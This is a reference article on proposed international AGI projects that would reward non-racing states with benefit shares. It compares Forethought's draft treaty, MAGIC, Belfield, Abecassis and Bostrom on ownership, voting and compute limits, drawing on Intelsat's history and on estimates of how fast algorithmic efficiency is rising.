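# Joint international AGI projects that offer benefit shares to states that do not race

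## What a joint AGI project with benefit shares is

A joint AGI project with benefit shares is a proposed bargain between states. Some governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and give benefit shares to other governments that promise not to build it. A benefit share can be money, access to the finished systems, part-ownership or security guarantees. The promise not to build is called restraint. No group of states has struck this bargain over AI, so knowledge of it comes from draft treaties, formal models and older cases involving satellites and nuclear energy.

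The most detailed version is a draft treaty from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), nine founding countries led by the United States build AGI through an organisation they own jointly, and members stop large training runs outside it. A non-member that also stops such runs, and that launches no cyberattacks or other aggression against members, is "in good standing". It receives a fraction of the profits, the right to buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody will use the technology against its sovereignty. A country that keeps racing loses all AI-related trade.

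The author expects to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of this work as unfinished research that the organisation does not plan to continue. The draft is good evidence of what the terms could look like, but not evidence that a government would sign them.

### What the project would build

AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people can. Forethought's definition is stricter than most, since the system must also work more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) notes that the term has no agreed definition and cites a looser one, under which AI need only beat people at "most economically valuable work". The difference between "most" and "essentially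 all" matters because a treaty would base deadlines on when AGI arrives. Forethought's draft is an interim arrangement, which its members must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met the definition.

Building such a system takes computing power, or compute, from very large numbers of specialised chips in datacenters. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its day, so the size that counts as frontier changes over time. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a legal ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Forethought's figure in January 2026 is 10^27, a thousand times higher,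 and the project could change it later. The figure is probably higher partly because training runs have grown, and partly because Forethought mainly wants to catch models that could automate AI research.

Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them has the model, although running it on a large scale still takes chips. A state could pay for a project and lose its lead in one theft, which is why both proposals call for extreme security.

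### Why a state would fear a rival's AGI

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every other state. AGI might confer one by automating AI research. An AGI can, by definition, do the work of the engineers who built it. Its owner can run many copies at once and have them improve the next model, which then does the same job better. A lead of a few months might grow this way until nobody could close it.

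Forethought calls this an intelligence explosion. It says political leaders might come to think that algorithms could improve enough within a year for the same chips to do 100,000 times as much, and that the economy could double every year. After five years at that rate, an economy would be 32 times its original size, while a rival growing at 3% a year would be about 16% larger. In a companion note, *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the explosion were large enough.

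All of this is conjecture. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to expect an intelligence explosion. But a government can act on the fear of an explosion without being sure it will happen. If it thinks a rival will reach one first, it can race, try to stop the rival, or negotiate.

Forethought compares a coalition with three alternatives. The first is a project run by the US government alone. Compared with that, a coalition would keep any single country from controlling the result, and pooled resources might produce a longer lead, which the project could use to pause when it needed time. But decisions would be slower, and more people could leak secrets. Compared with regulated private companies, a coalition would mean fewer racers but more concentrated power. A project under the United Nations would have more legitimacy,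 but Forethought passes over it, mostly because it looks less feasible and could stall in the Security Council. Forethought also concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China, and that leaving China out could itself lead to racing or conflict. This concession is important because China is the state whose restraint would be most valuable.

### CERN, Intelsat and MAGIC

Proposals for joint AI projects borrow from a small stock of models, and the names now cover quite different things.

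CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. Its members pay for machines that none of them would build alone, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and scientists from many countries use them. Membership does not require a state to give up building its own collider.

Intelsat was an international organisation that governments set up in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. Governments invested in the network, which sold its services commercially. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model in place of the usual ones, CERN and the Manhattan Project, arguing that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for science or war.

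MAGIC is only a proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest making one highly secure facility the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a global moratorium on large training runs to prevent its development elsewhere. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before. They do not address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible.

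A joint project can offer benefits in exchange for restraint only if it excludes some states. Member countries would control the "CERN for AI" proposed by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The first members would be EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The proposal includes benefit sharing, but only among participating governments and businesses, which would receive benefits for contributing rather than for not racing. The European Commission seems to use the label even more loosely. *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business, criticises the Commission for appropriating such terms and diluting them.

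Forethought's plan takes its form of ownership from Intelsat, but its exclusivity is closer to MAGIC's. It differs from MAGIC mainly in how it treats states outside the organisation. Under MAGIC, signatories receive the benefits, and states that refuse to sign or fail to comply face export controls on AI chips. Under Forethought's draft, a state can decline to join and still receive benefits, provided it does not train frontier AI. In the MAGIC proposal, Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced research. They expect states without access to the inner laboratory to sign anyway, for the economic benefits and for their own safety. Those states would make the same trade as under Forethought's plan, giving up frontier AI for a share of the benefits from somebody else's.

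### From 1946 to the draft treaty

The idea of international ownership of a dangerous technology goes back to 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority to own and manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy.

Work on international institutions for AI began in earnest in 2023. That July, Lewis Ho and colleagues published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a survey that described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and model access they need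 for safety work. The survey assigns access for poorer states to the Collaborative and rules on dangerous development to the Governance Organisation. The later bargain joins these two functions by offering access to states that hold back, which the survey does not propose.

MAGIC followed in October 2023 and combined building, sharing and prohibition. Forethought's report on Intelsat and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both appeared in March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects. Forethought's draft treaty came out on 26 January 2026, and the accompanying note includes threats of this kind among the reasons Washington might accept partners. If the United States went ahead alone, other countries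 might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on datacenters or even war.

### Where things stand in December 2026

American companies build the most powerful models, and the United States and China have a large share of the leading researchers, the compute and the investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can match either country alone. One reason is cost, as Forethought expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

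Events in June 2026 showed other countries the risk of depending on a foreign AI model. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy (2026) recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* how the American developer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access. It later lifted the order, but the episode is about the most relevant evidence available to a state weighing a benefit share, because it shows that access to a foreign model lasts only as long as the developer's government allows.

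The same three authors call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is large and progress is fast, a promise of access is valuable, and the state that controls access has a strong reason to ration it. If the premium is small, a country can get most of what it needs from open models without promising anything in return, so the bargain is much less attractive.

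People disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. That year is nearly over, and no system meets Forethought's definition. Winter-Levy and colleagues treat how fast AI will advance as an open question and look for strategies that would serve a government whether progress is fast or slow. States have less room to wait with a treaty on benefit shares, since they would have to agree on it before anyone had built AGI.

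No government has publicly adopted a project that pays outsiders for restraint, but some are starting to develop AI jointly without such payments. On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are setting up this research laboratory with the European Commission, and it will combine public computing capacity with private investment. It looks more like CERN than like either exclusive plan. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, initial funding exceeds €1 billion, work should start in the second quarter of 2027, and the laboratory will work on frontier models so that Europe relies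 less on American and Chinese providers. That purpose is a reason to enter the race. The budget is about a thousandth of what Forethought expects a single leading training run to cost by 2030.

The European Commission has also chosen a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. Anyone can use an open model, including states that race, so the consortium can't offer access to it as a reward for not racing.

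Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 addressed parts of the bargain separately. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and raised the possibility of an international body to verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, though the British prime minister wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. In October, the United States and 16 other countries backed a scheme to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). In November, the signatories of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) reaffirmed their interest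 in AI that is safe and "widely available to all". The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen that month and, in the columnist Gideon Rachman's judgement, agreed nothing of significance (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Some governments want oversight, others offer access, and a few have begun to build together, but nobody has made any of these conditional on another. Whether anyone should try depends on whether states would accept a share of the benefits in place of their own programme, whether both sides would keep their word once AGI existed, and whether the project could survive threats of sabotage from states that distrust it.

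## Who would own, govern and run the project

The owners of a joint project would decide when to release a model, who may use it and, under Forethought's plan, which outside states have kept their promise not to race. A state that takes a benefit share therefore depends on which other governments hold votes and how they use them.

Five designs are detailed enough to compare. Two are Forethought's draft treaty and MAGIC. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China. It would belong to "bridge powers", meaning countries with real AI talent and computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier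 alone. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes no treaty project and would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in AI companies.

| Design | Who belongs | Who decides | Who builds | Where the machines stand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | Nine founders; other countries and large companies can buy in | Members, by equity; the US holds 52% | Companies under contract | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |
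| MAGIC | Any state that signs | No voting rule given | The project's own scientists | One secure site in a neutral country |
| Belfield | The US, allied democracies and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | Partner companies | The US |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers | Appointed managers, overseen by member states | The project's own core facilities | A few sites in member countries |
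| Bostrom | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | One or more companies | Several countries, if security allows |

None of the five proposals has been tried. Forethought's plan borrows enough from Intelsat, which did operate, that Intelsat's history is the closest thing to a test.

### Intelsat from 1962 to 2001

Intelsat began partly as a way to preempt a satellite network that AT&T was planning. AT&T carried almost all international calls from the United States, and it told the American regulator about its plan in 1960. According to Forethought's history, officials expected AT&T's network to serve rich countries, because most of the traffic ran between the United States and Europe. The US government also wanted coverage of poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. After Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President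 Kennedy asked how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system in a report, and Kennedy accepted both.

The Defense Department wanted a private owner for the system because it expected legislation to take too long. The State and Justice departments wanted a public one. As a compromise, the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 set up a private company under some government influence, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Communications carriers took half the shares and the general public took the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. COMSAT (1978) dates its founding to 1 February 1963 and describes its task as building a global commercial system with organisations in other countries.

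The United States needed foreign consent to ground stations and radio frequencies, but it did not need foreign money to build the satellite system. COMSAT's first share sale raised $200 million, the estimated cost of the whole system in the 1964 agreement, and the company had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. Washington kept the talks away from the UN, where it expected demands for one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. Governments began signing in August 1964, two years after the Act.

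The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the rules in full. Each signatory had a quota, a percentage that set its payments, its share of the satellites and its votes. The committee that ran the organisation had to try for unanimity, and by Forethought's account it usually succeeded. When it failed, a majority of votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so the United States could decide such matters alone.

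Fourteen kinds of decision were harder to pass, including those on the type of satellite, the main budgets, charges to users, large contracts and launches. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for some decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, enough to meet the lower margin if they voted with the Americans, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The committee also needed 8.5 votes beyond those of the largest member to open a meeting.

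Forethought puts the American share at 60.1% at the start, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but these figures don't fit the agreement. It limited all later joiners to 17% in total and cut the founders' quotas in proportion to make room, so each founder kept at least 83% of its original quota. A starting share of 60.1% could therefore have fallen to 49.9%, just short of a majority. A minimum of 50.5% implies a starting share of at least 60.8%, so the 60.1% is probably a slip for about 61%. With either starting share, the United States would have kept its veto over the fourteen listed matters, because the other members together could never outvote it by the required 12.5 votes.

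COMSAT was a signatory and also managed the whole system under the committee's general direction. It put the engineering out to tender and chose the best equipment at the best price. Where bids were equally good, the work was supposed to go to member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. Contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. Every signatory could use inventions made under these contracts in the satellite system without paying royalties, which was a large part of what the Europeans wanted.

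Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965. Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen joined that year, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for favourable terms in 1964. The interim agreement set a target of January 1970 for permanent arrangements but stayed in force until they were ready, so the Americans lost nothing by delaying. Talks opened in February 1969 and stalled over competing drafts until Japan and Australia offered a compromise. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system. COMSAT handed over management to Intelsat itself in a transition that ended in 1979. Each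 country had one vote in a new assembly, while larger users had more weight in two other bodies.

The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Its founding agreement describes cooperation based on respect for states' sovereignty and independence, but few states joined and the system stayed small. Cheaper alternatives harmed Intelsat more: domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices there, and because its rules required it to charge all customers the same prices, poor countries paid less too. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to pay for goodwill, and governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

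Forethought calls this a proof of concept, which is fair as far as ownership goes. The United States had a commanding technical lead, yet it accepted shared ownership, let its allies block important decisions and later gave up its majority. But it expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it was trading influence it would probably have lost anyway for a quick start on its own terms. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if its dominance in AI grows, and an intelligence explosion would make that dominance grow very fast.

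The history is also weak evidence about restraint. Forethought describes the interim agreements as ruling out regional systems, but none of the main agreement's fifteen articles forbids a member to build its own system. The preamble mentions a "single global" system only as an aim. Members mostly held back because they lacked the ability to build their own systems, and they built them in the 1970s as more of them became able to.

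### Who gets in

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, can buy equity and join on lesser terms. Forethought admits that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that a small group may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

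Forethought would like the eight others to form a coalition before they approach Washington, since they would bargain better together. They would have more to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1964. The Dutch company ASML is currently the only supplier of the machines that print advanced chips. The allies could withhold such equipment, close their markets to American AI or start their own project. Forethought thinks most of these threats are unlikely today but more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is near. In return, Washington would get help with the cost, foreign researchers and priority access to scarce chips.

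Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join, although the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Taiwan could be admitted later as "Chinese Taipei". Belfield would include Taiwan and TSMC and exclude China. Belfield argues that CERN could admit rivals because particle physics has little military use, whereas a rival inside an AGI project could steal the model. MAGIC needs both the United States and China, because its moratorium would achieve little without them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the two countries could champion the project together.

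The bridge powers' project would leave out both the United States and China, and the obvious objection is that it would be too small to compete. Abecassis and colleagues themselves give figures that support this objection. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing capacity equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. China had the equivalent of 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000, almost fourteen times as much as its G7 partners combined.

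They reply that success does not depend only on money and chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less than the leaders spent, and five planned European gigafactories would each add more than 100,000 chips by 2027. A joint project could also bet on promising methods that need less scale, and would leave its members with better data and more trained people even if it never caught up. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the bridge powers' strength, since it includes researchers from other countries who have settled in the United States.

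The case depends heavily on how much frontier AI will cost. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the computing cluster behind it. Extending their growth rates to 2030 gives about $38 billion for the run and $74 billion for the cluster. Several rich countries could raise that together. If the cost is $1 trillion, as Forethought expects, the bridge powers probably could not afford to compete.

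They ask nobody to hold back, so their project alone would add a competitor. It could still lead to a bargain, because it resembles the coalition that Forethought wants the eight smaller founders in its plan to form before they talk to Washington. The European laboratory EFAI might grow into something similar, although only two of its seven countries, Germany and the Netherlands, are among Forethought's proposed founders.

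### Who can outvote whom

Forethought's draft gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average. It reserves 10% for states in good standing and offers the remaining 23% for sale in stages. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals cannot vote their shares. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone.

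Major decisions need a two-thirds vote. In the draft treaty, these include which company builds the AGI, what principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. They also include amending the treaty and ruling on whether a non-member is in good standing. Forethought says the allies would meaningfully constrain American power on these decisions.

Whether they would depends on which equity votes. Forethought does not work this out, and the sums below are this reference's own.

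| Equity that carries a vote | US share of the vote | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 52 of 100, or 52.0% | No, it needs 14.7 more |
| All but the 10% for states in good standing | 52 of 90, or 57.8% | No, it needs 8 more |
| All but the 23% for sale | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| The founders' equity only | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | Yes |

If all the equity carries voting rights, the United States and all eight other founders together hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point above the two-thirds required. If almost any one of the other founders refused its support, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

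If companies and individuals buy the whole 23%, the constraint disappears, because the United States then has 67.5% of the votes that count. The same could happen on the project's first day if unsold shares carry no vote, and members would choose the company and write the AI's principles in those early months. The 10% for states in good standing may not vote either. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members have none, but the voting clause makes no exception for them. If they have no vote, the United States can decide everything alone once companies and individuals have bought 12 of the 23 percentage points. It could then rule by itself that a country had lost its good standing and therefore its benefit share.

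Forethought's summary of the proposal includes a second test that would prevent this, under which a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision, even with only 7% or 8% of the equity between them. The draft treaty omits this test and requires only two-thirds of the vote, so the two texts describe quite different organisations. Forethought does not explain the difference, which may be an oversight in unfinished work.

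Intelsat avoided the problem by measuring its threshold from the largest member's vote, so the United States always needed 12.5 votes beyond its own, no matter how few other votes there were. The same formula would have the same effect in Forethought's scheme, even if only the founders voted.

The main objection to this design is that the United States would dominate it. Forethought replies that the United States already leads in AI, that it would refuse anything much less favourable, and that the most likely alternative is an American project in which the allies have no say. This is a reasonable defence of the 52%, but not of a two-thirds rule that can stop working when a few large companies buy shares.

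Belfield expects the allies to get less. Requiring consensus could cause gridlock, and giving each state one vote would let the allies outvote the United States. More likely, the US government would make the decisions, and the allies would be informed or give advice. To protect themselves, the allies could complain and, if that failed, leave with their money, talent and chip-making equipment. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and several allies help pay for, with each ally's access depending on how much it contributes.

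Partners' threat to leave is strongest before the project succeeds. In Belfield's own account of the Manhattan Project, for example, Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, had no part in the decisions and could not get the bomb after the war. Belfield also doubts that the East Asian allies would defy the United States, which they rely on for defence against China.

Under open global investment, investors could gain influence over an AGI project by buying shares in it. Bostrom's example is a US-based public company, AGI Corp. Anyone could buy its class A shares, which carry one vote each. Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could also buy class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class C shares, with a thousand votes each, would go mainly to founders and other key parties. Rival governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one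 country.

Holders of a small fraction of the shares could control the project. On these illustrative numbers, if 0.1% of shares were class C and the rest class A, the class C holders would have just over half the votes. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread, but the share classes alone would not ensure that.

The host government could also seize the company. Bostrom considers this a serious risk, and thinks an AGI company might be more exposed than an arms manufacturer because it would earn enormous profits and employ few people. The proposal includes three ways to deter seizure. The company could put datacenters and intellectual property abroad, governments could promise by law or treaty not to nationalise it, and politically powerful people at home would own shares. The last, which is the most original part of the proposal, relies on wealthy Americans to defend foreign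 investors' property in order to protect their own.

Neither of the other designs, MAGIC and the one by Abecassis and colleagues, has a voting rule. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed managers who can act quickly under the oversight of member states, and they leave most of the details to the founders.

### Who does the work, and where

Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AGI. The project would own the models, and the companies would work for a fee or perhaps for the right to sell them. It would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, partly to attract the companies and partly to build a lead that would let it proceed more cautiously later. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States, where electricity is cheaper and easier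 to expand than in most of the other founding countries. The other half would be in other founding countries, whose leaders would also have access to kill switches.

Belfield would start smaller. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, since companies would already have bought the current one. They would build one cluster, train one frontier model and then decide whether to pay for the next. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers would then have to join the partnership or work on smaller models, even though no law would ban them from competing.

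Belfield would put all the computers in the United States, partly because spreading a training run over several sites is inefficient. In one experiment, training a small model that way took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Abecassis and colleagues would use computers in several countries, though they accept that concentrating them would improve performance somewhat. They would also have fewer core facilities than members, so that enough good researchers work in the same place.

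MAGIC is the only design in which one institution does everything itself. Its scientists would work in isolated groups on computers cut off from the internet, and would promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both superpowers. The laboratory would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as existing ones. If that worked, it would move on to stronger systems; otherwise it would stop and wait for new ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single laboratory might be slow to find those ideas. They suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure.

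Leaks are a danger in any of these plans. Bostrom suspects that an international laboratory would be especially hard to protect because its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that determined states can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak and remained secret from 1942 to 1946. However, the Soviet Union knew about the project even though the public did not. Belfield names several of the spies who passed information to Moscow. The most important may have been Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who joined the project through an ally.

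Belfield answers that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence and weapons technology with allies and has learned to trust their security. The American security services would guard the clusters. Staff would undergo intrusive vetting and might work in windowless rooms without their phones. On the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale, companies in 2024 had not reached level three, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state takes level four or five. Belfield expects that reaching those levels would slow research and drive some people away, and that companies would not do so unless governments made them all act together.

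An allied project would probably leak more than a purely American one but less than the companies do now. Belfield ranks them the same way, and the ranking seems right, although it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

### Slowness and concentrated power

Joint projects are often slow. The F-35, which Belfield offers as a model, is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Intelsat, which Forethought counts as a quick success, was fast by the standards of international organisations, but global coverage still came eight years after Kennedy's announcement. An AGI project that started in 2026 and took as long would finish in 2034, several years after some forecasters expect AGI.

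Forethought's remedy is to start with few members and interim terms, and to let a simple majority, in practice the United States, settle routine matters. The project would move faster, but fewer states would share control of it. Abecassis and colleagues' remedy is to appoint independent managers, which would also give the states that pay for the project less control over it.

Bostrom's open global investment model avoids most of the delay by using existing institutions. In a preamble to a later version of the paper, he describes the model as "basically the status quo". People already buy shares in companies that own or supply AI developers, and courts already enforce shareholders' rights. No government would have to raise a trillion dollars. But the model also keeps what many people dislike about the status quo, including an immense windfall for founders and early investors. Governments could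 tax some of that windfall, as they tax other profits.

A more serious worry is that a successful joint project would put the most powerful technology in the world under one management. Belfield acknowledges that the partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The reply is that rising costs are already pushing the field towards very few companies, and that Congress and the courts could supervise a public project more closely than a private one. This is only partly convincing. Four competing companies can expose each other's failures and give customers alternatives, and a government that owned part of the only project might not want the courts to examine it closely.

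Forethought shares this worry about its own plan, but argues that coalition members would insist on checks because they would fear being dominated by one another. That is plausible during negotiations, when each member can still refuse to sign. The rule that six founders must agree therefore matters more, because it is the strongest check in the proposal and the draft treaty leaves it out.

Bostrom considers it safer to keep the company and the government apart, so that each can stop the other. Open investment would also spread ownership more widely than an American state project. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of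 humanity.

The comparison is correct but narrow. It sets open investment against only the least inclusive alternative, with no figure for a coalition of nine countries or for a scheme like Forethought's, which would distribute 5% of its equity by population to countries that could never afford to buy it. It also measures share ownership rather than voting power, which the different share classes could make far more unequal.

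Bostrom's plan would not require foreign shareholders to limit their own AI development. China could buy its 20% and keep racing, and Bostrom concedes that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to stop, though owning them might lead those rivals to race a little less hard. The United States could offer the more powerful class C shares only to countries that accept limits on AI, which would make them a kind of benefit share. Bostrom also acknowledges that China might be more willing to close its own programme in favour of a project jointly owned by governments than in favour of an American company.

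## What a state would give up, and how others would check

Under the treaty drafts, a state promises that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than a set number of FLOP unless the project agrees. The drafts use the size of a training run as a substitute for what the model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors therefore could not directly test a state's promise of restraint.

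Hausenloy and colleagues would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC. Governments would order cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' runs, to refuse larger ones. Forethought's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP. A member may exceed it if the project approves the run and can check that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Non-members stay in good standing if they have "verifiably" not tried to exceed the limit without permission. The draft does not explain what would count as verification, or whether a company's run counts against its government. A company's run would have to count, since companies train nearly all of the largest models. Forethought's summary of the plan is stricter than the treaty text, and has members ban all frontier runs outside the project.

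The fullest account of how states could check one another comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders think that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt in which nobody trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and nobody could put more than 10^23 FLOP into further training of an existing model. The draft offers no benefit shares, because nobody would be building AGI, but a project that did offer them would also have to find hidden training runs.

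The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times MAGIC's limit and half of Forethought's. It also estimates that the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a developer that kept to this trend would have passed Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP around the end of that year, and at least one probably has without publishing the figure.

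Who gives something up depends on whether the limit is set at 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, including China's DeepSeek-V3, so a ban at that level would stop programmes already under way. Crossing 10^27 within a year would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of roughly $1 billion. That is about two-fifths of the AI computing capacity that the G7 countries other than the United States had between them in late 2025. For most governments, a promise to stay below 10^27 would mean giving up an option they were not using, but it would restrict American companies at once and Chinese ones before long.

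### Why a fixed line erodes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes a run of C FLOP today will take one of C/r^t FLOP after t years. With r = 3, a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP now will need 10^27/9, or about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, in two years, which is roughly a fifth of what Grok 4 took.

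Scher and colleagues use a rate of three, which has a fair amount of support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between about 3 and 4, though one is a guess by Dario Amodei. Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a common scale, gets figures above the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI now describes the fall as several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

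MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares training compute with test scores and finds that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 or 60 per year, depending on how one averages the results. It forecasts a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This rate of decline is probably the most relevant one for a treaty, because a state that broke its promise would mostly be copying the leader.

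| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years to match a 10^27 run | H100s needed to do it in one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^27 | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3,600 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 320 |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 80 |

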